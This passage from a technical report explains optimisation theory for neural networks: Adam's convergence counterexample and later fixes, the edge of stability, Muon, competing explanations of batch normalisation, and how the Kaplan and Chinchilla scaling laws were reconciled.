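At the first step, m̂ equals g and v̂ equals g², so every parameter moves by almost exactly η, whether its gradient is 100 or 0.01. Under plain gradient descent, the parameter with the larger gradient would move 10,000 times as far. Later, a parameter whose gradient keeps the same sign still moves by about η per step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter barely moves.

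Adam became the default for language models because the obvious alternative, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), does much worse on them. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (Kunstner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers consider SGD unable to train some models and sometimes leave it out of comparisons. Most developers now use AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

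### The proof and the counterexample

Kingma and Ba's proof concerned a setting called online convex optimisation. At each step, the algorithm picks a point, then receives that step's convex loss function and incurs the loss at that point. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single point in hindsight. Kingma and Ba claimed that Adam's average regret per step goes to zero if the learning rate at step t is proportional to 1/√t.

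*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) identified the error. The proof assumed that the effective learning rate, η/√v, never rises. This is true of SGD with a shrinking learning rate, but Adam's v falls whenever recent gradients are smaller than earlier ones, which can raise the effective learning rate.

Their counterexample has a single parameter x, which must stay between −1 and 1. The loss is 3x at the first step, −x at the second and −x at the third, and the cycle then repeats. The three losses add up to x, so the best point is −1. Suppose β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 0.1. After a few cycles, v settles into a repeating pattern:

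| Gradient | v after the update | Movement of x, in learning rates |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | −1.05 |
| −1 | 1.72 | +0.76 |
| −1 | 1.07 | +0.97 |

Each cycle therefore moves x by about 0.68 learning rates towards +1, the worst point available, whereas plain gradient descent would move it by one learning rate towards −1. Adam goes the wrong way because the large gradient enters v just before the division, which shrinks that gradient's step by a factor of almost three. By the time the small gradients arrive, most of the large gradient's contribution to v has decayed, so their steps shrink much less.

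A β₂ of 0.1 is far from anything developers use, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. The default settings satisfy this condition, since √0.999 is about 0.9995. They also proposed a fix, AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate can never rise. They proved that AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero on convex problems, and it did about as well as Adam or better in their small experiments, but most developers stayed with Adam.

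### Problem first or settings first

*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, explains why the theorem and the practice don't conflict. (This is a different Zhang from the one behind the random-label experiments.) The developers of GPT-3, Llama and DeepSeek all used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which also fall inside the supposed divergence region. But Reddi and colleagues fix the settings first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails to converge, whereas developers start with a problem and tune the settings to suit it. Every setting can therefore fail on some problem even if every problem has a setting that works.

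In the counterexample, v hardly changes during a cycle of three gradients when β₂ = 0.999. All three gradients therefore shrink by about the same factor, and x moves about 0.52 learning rates per cycle in the right direction. Adam with this setting still fails on other problems, such as one gradient of 100,000 followed by 99,999 gradients of −1. The large gradient moves x about 32 learning rates towards −1. After about 16,000 steps v has decayed, and most of the remaining gradients each move x by nearly a full learning rate towards +1. Someone facing this problem could choose a β₂ still closer to 1.

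Zhang and colleagues prove that Adam converges if β₁ < √β₂ and β₂ is above a threshold that depends on the problem. They assume that the training data form a fixed number of batches, n, and that the learning rate shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. The loss must have a lower limit, and the curvature of each batch's loss must be bounded. They also limit how much the batch gradients can differ by requiring the sum of their squares to be at most D₁ times the squared overall gradient, plus a constant D₀. Unlike the original proof, theirs doesn't need the loss to be convex. It also doesn't assume bounded gradients, an assumption that would have ruled out divergence from the start.

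"Converges" has a weak meaning here. If D₀ is zero, which is plausible for a network large enough to fit every example, the smallest expected gradient so far goes to zero. Training therefore gets close to a critical point, where the loss is locally flat, but the loss there may still be high. If D₀ is positive, Adam only reaches a neighbourhood of the critical points, which shrinks as β₂ approaches 1. For small β₂, the parameters provably go to infinity on some problems.

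The threshold is also strict. Developers usually reshuffle the data on every pass, and the version of the theorem for that case requires 1 − β₂ to be at most (1 − β₁ⁿ)/n^5.5. With β₁ = 0.9 and only ten batches, β₂ must be at least about 0.999998, so the theorem doesn't cover the default of 0.999, let alone 0.95. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the threshold is sufficient, not that it is tight. Their theorem shows that safe settings exist, but the evidence that the usual settings are safe still comes from experiments.

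Some of that evidence fits the theory well. Zhang and colleagues tried 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on each of two image datasets. Adam did well with a large β₂ for almost every β₁, but the error was about 1.4 times larger when both were small. The theory also implies that smaller batches need a larger β₂, because they divide the data into more pieces. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters in which the best β₂ was 0.999 for batches of 64 and 0.95 for batches of 2,048 or more.

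Other recent theorems are negative. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen, 2026) proves that Adam's parameters can fail to settle at any point if batch sizes are bounded and the learning rate does not go to zero. This happens even on a simple quadratic loss, and when training deep networks that cannot fit the data perfectly. SGD has the same limitation, because each random batch keeps moving the parameters. The result is less serious than the title suggests, since parameters that keep moving slightly can still give a low loss. Dereich and colleagues also cite a proof that, with a small constant learning rate, Adam eventually spends most of its time near critical points. A more surprising result in their review is that, for certain networks with one hidden layer, the probability that Adam fails to find the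 lowest possible loss tends to one as the layer gets wider.

### The edge of stability

Theory had trouble with plain gradient descent too. Consider the loss ½ax², which has curvature a everywhere and its minimum at zero. The gradient is ax, so one step with learning rate η gives

new x = x − ηax = (1 − ηa)x

Each step multiplies x, the displacement from the minimum, by 1 − ηa. If a is between 0 and 2/η, this factor is between −1 and 1, and x shrinks towards zero. If a is greater than 2/η, the factor is below −1, so x changes sign at every step and grows in size without limit. The toy model at the start of this report had a curvature of 8, so its learning rate had to be below 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.3, the factor is −1.4, which is why its steps landed farther and farther from the minimum.

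With many parameters, the direction of greatest curvature becomes unstable first, so the sharpness has to stay below 2/η. Standard proofs assume that the sharpness never exceeds some number C and that η is less than 2/C. Each step then lowers the loss by at least η(2 − ηC)/2 times the squared size of the gradient. The natural explanation for why gradient descent works on neural networks was that their sharpness stays below 2/η.

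Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, measured the sharpness and found that it instead kept rising until it reached 2/η, then hovered at or just above that value for most of the remaining training. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over longer periods. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient on the whole training set, so that random sampling would not affect the results. The same happened with many network designs, including a small transformer and networks with batch normalisation, which some researchers had credited with smoothing the loss.

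Lowering the learning rate partway through a run made the sharpness start rising again immediately, until it reached the new limit. Gradient descent seems always to head for sharper regions, with only instability holding it back.

A developer could avoid the instability with a small enough learning rate, but training would then take too many steps to be practical. When researchers trained one standard image network with vanishingly small steps, the sharpness rose from about 6 to about 2,228. Staying below the limit throughout would require a learning rate under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 steps, whereas the network finished training in 329 steps at a learning rate of 0.16. The proofs are correct, but their central assumption is false at any practical learning rate.

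These measurements apply strictly to full-batch training. With small random batches, the sharpness doesn't settle at a predictable value, although Cohen and colleagues note that larger learning rates and smaller batches both lower it.

### Why training does not blow up

Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explained what stops the oscillations from growing. Suppose the parameters are bouncing back and forth around a central point w, along the direction u in which the curvature is greatest. If x is the current displacement and S the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

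∇L(w + xu) ≈ ∇L(w) + xSu + ½x²∇S(w)

The first term is the ordinary gradient at w. The second produces the bouncing, but its effects largely cancel because x changes sign at every step. The last term always has the same sign because it involves x², and it is proportional to the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also moves the parameters slightly towards lower sharpness. Standard analyses leave this term out because they approximate the loss with a quadratic, whose curvature cannot change.

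Ordinary descent pushes the sharpness past 2/η, which makes the oscillations grow. Once they are large enough, the last term outweighs the push towards sharper regions and the sharpness drops below 2/η. The oscillations then die down and the cycle starts again. Damian and colleagues proved that under certain conditions gradient descent stays close to the path of another method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their proof assumes that only one direction is unstable at a time, but in practice several often are.

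Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, handled several unstable directions by giving up on predicting individual oscillations. They derived an equation for the average path, which they call a central flow. With one unstable direction, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)]

where σ² is the average of x². They didn't fit σ² to the training run. Only one value keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η, and they solved for it.

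This makes comparison with real training a demanding test. On an image transformer trained with a learning rate of 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 around step 2,900. From then on, the usual smooth approximation, which ignores the oscillations, drifted far from the actual parameters, while the central flow stayed close. The calculated σ² matched the measured size of the oscillations. The method also accurately predicted smoothed loss curves for several other network designs.

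The researchers derived a similar equation for RMSProp, which is essentially Adam without the averaging of gradients in step 1. The equation shows that RMSProp adapts its steps to the local curvature, and that its oscillations also steer it towards regions of lower curvature, where it can take larger steps.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge three limits of this work. The derivation is informal, so the theory is supported by its predictions rather than by a proof. It covers only full-batch training, whereas practical training uses random batches. It also assumes that sharpness tends to rise, without explaining why. Mathematicians have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks, but according to Simon and colleagues, nobody has a quantitative explanation for realistic networks.

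### Why Adam does better on language models

Knowing how an optimiser moves does not explain why Adam beats SGD by a wide margin on language tasks but only a small one on image tasks. In 2020, Jingzhao Zhang and colleagues proposed that gradient noise explains the difference. The gradient from a small batch differs from the gradient on the whole dataset, and on language tasks this error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are fairly common. Such errors could throw SGD off course, while Adam's division by √v̂ would limit their effect.

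Kunstner and colleagues tested whether heavy-tailed noise explains the gap between Adam and SGD. They trained models on two image tasks and three language tasks with increasingly large batches, up to the entire dataset, which removes the noise, and tuned the learning rate separately for each batch size. If noise caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk as the batches got larger. On the language tasks it grew, because Adam benefited from the larger batches and SGD hardly did. Heavy-tailed noise may still matter in small-batch training, but it can't be the main reason for a gap that persists without any noise.

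They then looked for the part of Adam responsible by testing sign descent. This method moves every parameter by the same amount and uses the gradient only to choose the direction, as Adam does at its first step. With small batches it sometimes did worse than SGD, but on the full dataset it closed most of the gap between SGD and Adam. The result narrowed down which feature of Adam helps, but did not explain why it helps with language in particular.

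A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the reason is rare words. A few words are very common and a huge number are rare, so the rare ones together make up much of any text. In a simplified model, each word has its own parameter w with loss ½w², weighted by the word's frequency. For a word that makes up 10% of the text, the curvature is 0.1, and a learning rate of 10 brings w to zero in one step. For a word that makes up 0.01%, the same learning rate reduces w by only 0.1% per step, so halving it takes 693 steps. Raising the learning rate hardly helps, since anything above 20 makes the common word's parameter diverge. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient, so word frequency doesn't affect the step size and both parameters move equally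 fast.

The researchers checked this by recreating the imbalance in images. They took a standard dataset of handwritten digits, with about 5,000 images of each digit, and added roughly 10,000 new classes with five images each. Gradient descent had no trouble with the original digits, but on the new dataset it made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data. Adam made progress on both halves. Giving rare words more weight in the loss also helped SGD on language data.

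This is good evidence that imbalance can cause a gap between Adam and gradient descent, because the researchers produced the gap by changing the data. Kunstner and colleagues do not claim that imbalance is the only cause, and they found artificial datasets with the same imbalance on which gradient descent is fast. The size of the gap also depends on how people train models. *Provable Benefit of SignGD* (2025) cites recent work in which, with small batches, carefully tuned SGD performed about as well as Adam. That fits the earlier finding that the gap grows with batch size, and it means some of Adam's advantage comes from the large batches developers prefer.

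### Muon

A newer optimiser, Muon, began to replace Adam before anyone had settled why Adam works. Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for the weight matrices inside a network. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. For each weight matrix, Muon keeps a running sum of past gradients, in which older gradients count for less, and sets all of the sum's non-zero singular values to 1 before taking a step. If the sum contains two patterns with strengths of 100 and 1, Muon moves equally far along both. Adam equalises the steps of individual parameters in a similar way, but does not account for how they fit together in a matrix.

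Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* that Muon is about twice as efficient as Adam in training. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 have adopted Muon, and Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in loss.

One explanation for Muon's advantage is that it learns rare items better, as Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. This extends the rare-word account of Adam. In the 2026 paper, Wang and colleagues compared single training steps of the two optimisers on a model with 124 million parameters. At the same validation loss, the steps were similar in size and gained about as much from following the gradient, but the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times as high, which cancelled more of the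 gain. The gap in curvature widened when they made the training data more unbalanced, so the two explanations may describe the same effect.

According to *When and Why Muon Wins* (Tao, Yu and colleagues, 2026), proofs have been slow to help because SGD already has the best possible worst-case guarantee under the standard assumptions about smoothness and noise. No theorem that uses only those assumptions can show that another method is better. The paper replaces them with assumptions suited to matrices and proves that Muon then needs fewer steps than SGD in the worst case, by a factor of at least m, the smaller dimension of the weight matrix, and up to m² when the gradient noise is concentrated in a few patterns.

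Their experiments partly support the theorem. In the language models they measured, the noise was concentrated, and on one with 1.34 billion parameters Muon reached a validation loss of 3.22, against 6.22 for SGD with momentum. On an image network the noise was spread evenly, and the two methods performed about equally well. But the theorem gives Muon an m-fold advantage even when the noise is spread evenly, so its worst-case factors are a poor guide to how much time Muon will save. The comparison is also with SGD, whereas developers choosing an optimiser for a language model want to know whether Muon will beat Adam.

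## Batch normalisation and the attempts to explain it

Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in *Batch Normalization* (2015), is the best-known way to make training easier by changing the network itself rather than the optimiser. It sped up training so much that it soon became a default in image networks. Ioffe and Szegedy also proposed a reason why it worked, but later experiments contradicted that explanation, and its replacement has also been challenged.

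### What the technique does

Each neuron in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. Batch normalisation usually acts on the weighted sum. During training the network handles a batch of examples at once, so a neuron has one sum, x, for each example. The technique rescales these numbers using their own mean, μ, and variance, σ²:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

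y = γx̂ + β

As in Adam, ε only guards against division by zero. The network learns the extra parameters γ and β for each neuron.

Suppose a neuron's sums for a batch of four examples are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean and variance are both 5, so the normalised values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Multiplying these by γ = 2 and adding β = 1 gives −1.68, 0.11, 1.89 and 3.68. Using γ = √5 and β = 5 instead would restore the original sums, so batch normalisation doesn't limit what the network can represent. If an update to earlier layers changed the sums to 20, 40, 60 and 80, or to 102, 104, 106 and 108, the normalised values would stay the same.

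As a side effect, the result for each example depends on the rest of the batch. If the 8 were a 28, the normalised value of the 2 would be −0.76 instead of −1.34. Developers don't want a finished network's answers to depend on which inputs arrive together, so after training the network uses fixed averages collected from the training data.

### The speed-up and the first explanation

Ioffe and Szegedy tested batch normalisation on Inception, a leading image network of the time, and counted the training steps the network needed to reach 72.2% accuracy on ImageNet.

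| Network | Learning rate | Steps to 72.2% | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0015 | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation | 0.0015 | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| With batch normalisation and other changes | 0.0075 | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
| The same, with a higher learning rate | 0.045 | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The other changes included weakening the regularisation and reducing the learning rate faster during training. Without normalisation, a learning rate of 0.0075 made the original network's parameters grow until the computer could no longer represent them.

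Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in what they called internal covariate shift. Covariate shift is the statistical term for a change in the distribution of a model's inputs. A layer inside a network gets its inputs from earlier layers, whose parameters change at every training step, so it must keep adapting as those inputs change. They argued that fixing the mean and variance of the inputs would let each layer learn from a more stable distribution.

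Ioffe and Szegedy's direct evidence came from a small network that classified handwritten digits. They tracked the inputs to one typical neuron in its last hidden layer and found them much steadier with normalisation. The normalised network was also more accurate, but the comparison could not show that the steadier inputs were the reason. In his alchemy talk, Rahimi complained that the field had accepted this explanation without evidence that steadier inputs improve training.

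### Making the inputs unstable on purpose

In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) trained an image network on CIFAR-10 with and without batch normalisation to test whether it steadies the inputs to each layer. Normalisation sped up training and raised test accuracy from 80% to 83%, but the inputs to the layers they examined were only marginally steadier.

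They then added random noise to every neuron's output after each normalisation layer. The noise shifted and stretched the outputs, and its mean and spread changed at every training step, so each layer kept receiving inputs from a different distribution. If batch normalisation helped by keeping inputs steady, the noise should have removed the benefit. The noisy network trained almost as well as the normalised network without noise and much better than the network without normalisation, even though its inputs were less stable than the latter's. The same amount of noise stopped the network without normalisation from training at all.

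This is strong evidence against the first explanation. The plain network's failure shows that unstable inputs can be harmful, but a normalised network trains well even when its inputs are made unstable, so steadying them can't be the main way normalisation helps training.

Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure based on gradients, since a defender could object that the mean and spread of a layer's inputs are the wrong things to measure. They computed a layer's gradient, updated all the earlier layers, and computed the gradient again on the same batch. A large difference means that the earlier updates have changed the layer's optimisation problem. Normalisation often made the difference larger. In a 25-layer network without nonlinear operations, the normalised version trained far better than the plain one, even though its gradients before and after the update were almost unrelated and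 the plain version's hardly changed.

### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, meaning that the loss and its gradient change more gradually as the parameters move. When the gradient changes slowly, it stays accurate over a longer step, so developers can use a higher learning rate.

To check this, they stopped at points along the training path and moved various distances in the direction of the gradient. The plain network's loss varied much more than the batch-normalised network's, and early in training its gradient changed nearly 100 times as much. They also tried three other ways of normalising, which made layer inputs shift more than in the plain network. All three smoothed the loss and helped training about as much as batch normalisation did.

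They supported the explanation with a theorem about adding a single normalisation layer. Let g list how strongly the loss responds to each of a neuron's m outputs in a batch, and let ĝ be the corresponding list once a normalisation layer follows the neuron. Then

|ĝ|² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × [|g|² − (sum of g)²/m − (g · x̂)²/m]

Normalisation cancels any change that moves all the outputs up or down together, so the part of the gradient that would produce such a change disappears. The last term removes the part that would stretch all the outputs away from their mean. In the batch of 2, 4, 6 and 8, suppose the loss responds only to the first output, with g = (4, 0, 0, 0). Then |g|² is 16 and the two subtracted terms are 4 and 7.2. If γ equals σ, the limit on |ĝ|² is 4.8, so the gradient is at most a little over half its former size.

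The theorem covers one added layer at one moment in training, with γ and β fixed. If γ is much larger than σ, the factor in front can outweigh the subtraction, although Santurkar and colleagues found that σ tends to be large in practice. They also proved a similar result about curvature, under extra conditions, but proved only worst-case bounds for the network's weights. Kohler, Daneshmand and colleagues (2018), in *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization*, objected that such smoothing could speed up gradient descent by a constant factor at most, and that the analysis covers only the direction of greatest curvature.

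### Testing the smoothness explanation

If normalisation smooths the loss, the loss should be smoother along the path that training takes. Cohen and colleagues tested this in an appendix to their paper on the edge of stability, the regime in which full-batch training holds the sharpness near 2/η. They used Santurkar and colleagues' own measure, "effective smoothness", which is the greatest rate at which the gradient changes along the direction of a step. Despite the name, a higher value means a rougher loss.

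Researchers trained a small image network with and without batch normalisation at the same set of learning rates. In both versions the measure started near zero, jumped to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there, yet the normalised version trained faster.

Cohen and colleagues also reinterpreted the original evidence. In one of Santurkar and colleagues' experiments, with a learning rate of 0.1, the measure had hovered around 20, which equals 2/0.1, for both networks. It was steadier with normalisation, but not lower. In another experiment the plain network had looked much rougher, but Santurkar's group had measured the gradient over a distance 30 times longer than an actual training step. When Cohen's group repeated the measurement over the actual step, the difference vanished.

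This test used only 5,000 images and full-batch gradient descent. There is also reason to expect no difference at the edge of stability, because the learning rate sets the sharpness there whatever the network's design. The result counts against the claim that normalisation keeps training on a smoother path at a given learning rate. It doesn't contradict the theorem or rule out a smoother loss farther from the path. The measurements at 30 times the step suggest that the loss is smoother there, and Cohen and colleagues think this may explain why normalised networks tolerate larger steps. That tolerance is well established. Inception needed normalisation to train at the learning rates that gave Ioffe and Szegedy their best results.

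### Other accounts

Kohler and colleagues proposed that normalisation helps by separating the length of a neuron's weight vector from its direction. Multiplying all the weights by ten multiplies the sums and their standard deviation by ten, so the normalised values don't change. The weights therefore control only the direction, and γ controls the length. Kohler and colleagues proved that, for some simple models with normally distributed data, gradient descent then shrinks the remaining error by at least a constant factor at each step, which is faster than the usual rate on those problems. The proof requires a learning rate that adapts at every step. They found no advantage on ordinary least squares, where plain gradient descent already converges this quickly.

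The same property affects how fast the direction of the weights changes. If the weights are ten times as long, the gradient is a tenth of the size, and a step of a given length turns the weights only a tenth as far. The direction therefore changes 100 times more slowly, so the effective learning rate is 100 times lower. Ioffe and Szegedy expected this to restrain weights that grow too large. But Gao, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Mechanism Study of Delayed Loss Spikes in Batch-Normalized Linear Models* that normalisation may also cause instability. They proved that the effective learning rate can rise slowly during a calm period until the weights suddenly turn away from the best direction and the loss jumps. The disturbance then lowers the effective rate again. Large models sometimes show late jumps in loss, but the full proof covers only linear regression on specially prepared data,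 and Gao and colleagues do not present it as a general explanation.

Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, addresses generalisation as well as speed. Than proves that normalisation layers can limit a network's sensitivity exponentially, and derives a generalisation bound from this. For example, dividing by a standard deviation of 2 halves the effect of any change in a layer's input, so ten such layers reduce the largest possible effect on the output by a factor of about 1,000. The argument assumes large variances, since dividing by a standard deviation below 1 would magnify changes instead. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes a more incidental benefit. Some common activation functions have mostly positive outputs, which makes the weights drift negative during training, and subtracting the mean happens to suppress the drift.

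### Transformers without normalisation

Language models mostly use relatives of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance across the numbers that represent a single token, so the other examples in the batch don't affect the result. A simpler version, RMSNorm, rescales the numbers without subtracting the mean.

Developers widely regarded such layers as essential until Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, replaced them with a function that computes no averages at all. The group, which included LeCun, had plotted the inputs of layer normalisation against its outputs in trained transformers. In the deeper layers the points formed an S-shaped curve. About 99% of them lay on its nearly straight middle section, while layer normalisation squashed the few extreme values. Zhu and colleagues imitated the curve with

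DyT(x) = γ tanh(αx) + β

where α is a single learned number for each layer. With α = 0.5, the tanh function turns inputs of 0.2, 2 and 50 into 0.10, 0.76 and 1.00.

An image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet with this function and 82.3% with layer normalisation. LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, trained with the same function, matched the average scores of the normalised versions on 15 tasks. Their training losses were within 0.01 of those versions, but they needed careful tuning of α's starting value.

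Zhu and colleagues hypothesised that normalisation is important because it squashes extreme values. When they removed the tanh and kept α, training on ImageNet collapsed, which supports the idea. However, α also tended to settle near 1 divided by the standard deviation of the inputs, so the network was learning part of what normalisation computes. In preliminary experiments, the function did not work well as a replacement for batch normalisation in older image networks. The explanation for layer normalisation in transformers may therefore not apply to batch normalisation.

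*Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) then searched for a better function and found that it should be centred near zero, respond to small inputs, and either always rise or always fall. Limiting the output to a fixed range helped, but some slowly growing functions without a limit also trained well. The best candidate, Derf, uses the error function, a different S-shaped curve, with a learned sideways shift. It beat layer normalisation on image classification (82.8% against 82.3%), image generation, speech and DNA tasks, but only matched it on GPT-2.

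Derf had a higher training loss than the normalised networks in every model Chen and colleagues compared, so its advantage must come from generalisation. They suggest that a fixed function overfits less because it cannot adapt to the statistics of the training data. Explanations based on faster optimisation would not have predicted that networks with a higher training loss would perform better.

### Using the first explanation to predict failures

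Teaching materials still disagree about why batch normalisation works. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) both teach the internal covariate shift explanation, while *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) prefers the explanation that batch normalisation makes the loss smoother, partly because this is easier to test.

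Engineers still use batch normalisation despite these disputes because they don't need to know which explanation is right. But someone who used the first explanation to predict where it would fail would have wrongly expected unstable layer inputs to ruin training, and would have had no particular reason to worry about small batches. With one example per batch, an ordinary neuron's mean equals its only value, so the normalised result is always zero. *Normalization Propagation* (2016) accepted that internal covariate shift was the problem to solve, but pointed out that batch normalisation cannot work with a batch of one and that batch averages may not represent the whole dataset. These weaknesses follow from the formula, regardless of why batch normalisation speeds up training.

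The first explanation could also give false confidence about new data, because it suggests that normalisation protects layers from shifting inputs. A trained network uses stored averages, which do not adjust to new data. Suppose the neuron in the earlier example stored a mean of 5 and a variance of 5, and photographs from a different camera then produce sums of 12, 14, 16 and 18. During training, the layer would have turned these into the same −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 as before. In use, it turns them into 3.13, 4.02, 4.92 and 5.81, which may be outside the range that later layers were trained on. Ioffe and Szegedy suggested that recomputing the stored averages might be enough to adapt a network to new data, but left this for future work.

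## Scaling laws and the tuning of large models

Engineers could find out that batch normalisation worked by training networks with and without it. But a developer can usually afford to train one of the largest language models only once, and must choose its size, the amount of training text and the learning rate before that run. Developers choose the size and amount of text using measured patterns that had no theory behind them. Many set the learning rate using a rule that theorists derived from the mathematics of infinitely wide networks.

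### Power laws for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss L followed a power law in the number of parameters N, the number of training tokens D and the compute C (the number of arithmetic operations in training), as long as the other two were not holding the model back:

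L ∝ N^(−0.076)

L ∝ D^(−0.095)

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Some of these trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by about 5%. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Varying the ratio of the network's width to its depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few percent.

Kaplan and colleagues wrote that they had no "solid theoretical understanding" of any of these laws. They also noticed that the laws contradict one another at large enough scales. They recommended increasing the amount of data only slowly as compute grows. At that rate, the data law allows the loss to fall by only about 6% for each tenfold increase in compute, while the compute law predicts 11%. They estimated that the contradiction would arise at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten, and that at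 least one law must fail by then.

### Dividing a larger budget

Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations. A developer with a fixed compute budget can therefore train a bigger model only by using less text. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, so the amount of data grows as only C^0.27. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data", and developers acted on this. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens, or about 1.7 per parameter.

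Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, some with as many as 16 billion parameters, and estimated the exponent in three ways. They got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model and data should grow about equally fast. The difference compounds quickly:

| Increase in compute | Exponent 0.73: model | Exponent 0.73: data | Exponent 0.50: model | Exponent 0.50: data |
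|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 155 times | 6.5 times | 32 times | 32 times |

They tested their answer on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained on 300 billion tokens. They used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks and, because it was smaller, needed less compute to run.

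One of the three estimates came from fitting a formula to the losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The other terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data. For a fixed compute budget, the loss is lowest where αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Since C = 6ND, the best N grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5.

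### Why the two answers differed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate gradually during training, and Kaplan's group had used one long schedule for every model, so their shorter runs stopped before the rate had come down. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation by reproducing Kaplan's result and then changing one thing at a time, over more than 900 training runs. On one of their two datasets, the exponent moved as follows:

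| Change, added to those above it | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Kaplan's set-up | 0.84 |
| Count the compute used by the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Match the learning rate schedule to the length of each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimiser for each model size, with no schedule | 0.50 |

The starting figure is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group had corrected their raw exponent, 0.88, for batch size. The schedule made little difference, and the final result agreed with Hoffmann's without a schedule. The warmup, when the learning rate rises from zero at the start of training, mattered more. Kaplan's group had used the same warmup of about 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed that many tokens just to finish the warmup, so small budgets seemed to call for a small model and a lot of data. Tuning the optimiser included raising Adam's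 β₂ for small batches, as the convergence theorem for Adam suggests.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) found that much of the gap comes from how Kaplan's group counted parameters. The group left out the embeddings, the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. By Pearce and Song's formula, embeddings add about 5% to a model with a billion other parameters, but they outnumber the other parameters almost five to one in a model with a million. When Pearce and Song removed the embeddings from Hoffmann's formula and simulated models in Kaplan's size range, they got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78, close to Kaplan's, even though the formula implies about 0.5 at large scale. The two papers differ on how much each cause contributed, but both reject Hoffmann's explanation and trace much of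 the error to parts of the network that matter mainly in small models.

Hoffmann's paper contained an error of its own. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of its charts and refitted the formula. The published version fitted the points badly and implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann's group had trained Chinchilla on 20. It also came with a margin of error so narrow that it would have required about 600,000 training runs. Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. Rounding made things worse, because printing β as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The corrected formula is

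L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

which gives a = 0.51 and about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Hoffmann's other two estimates.

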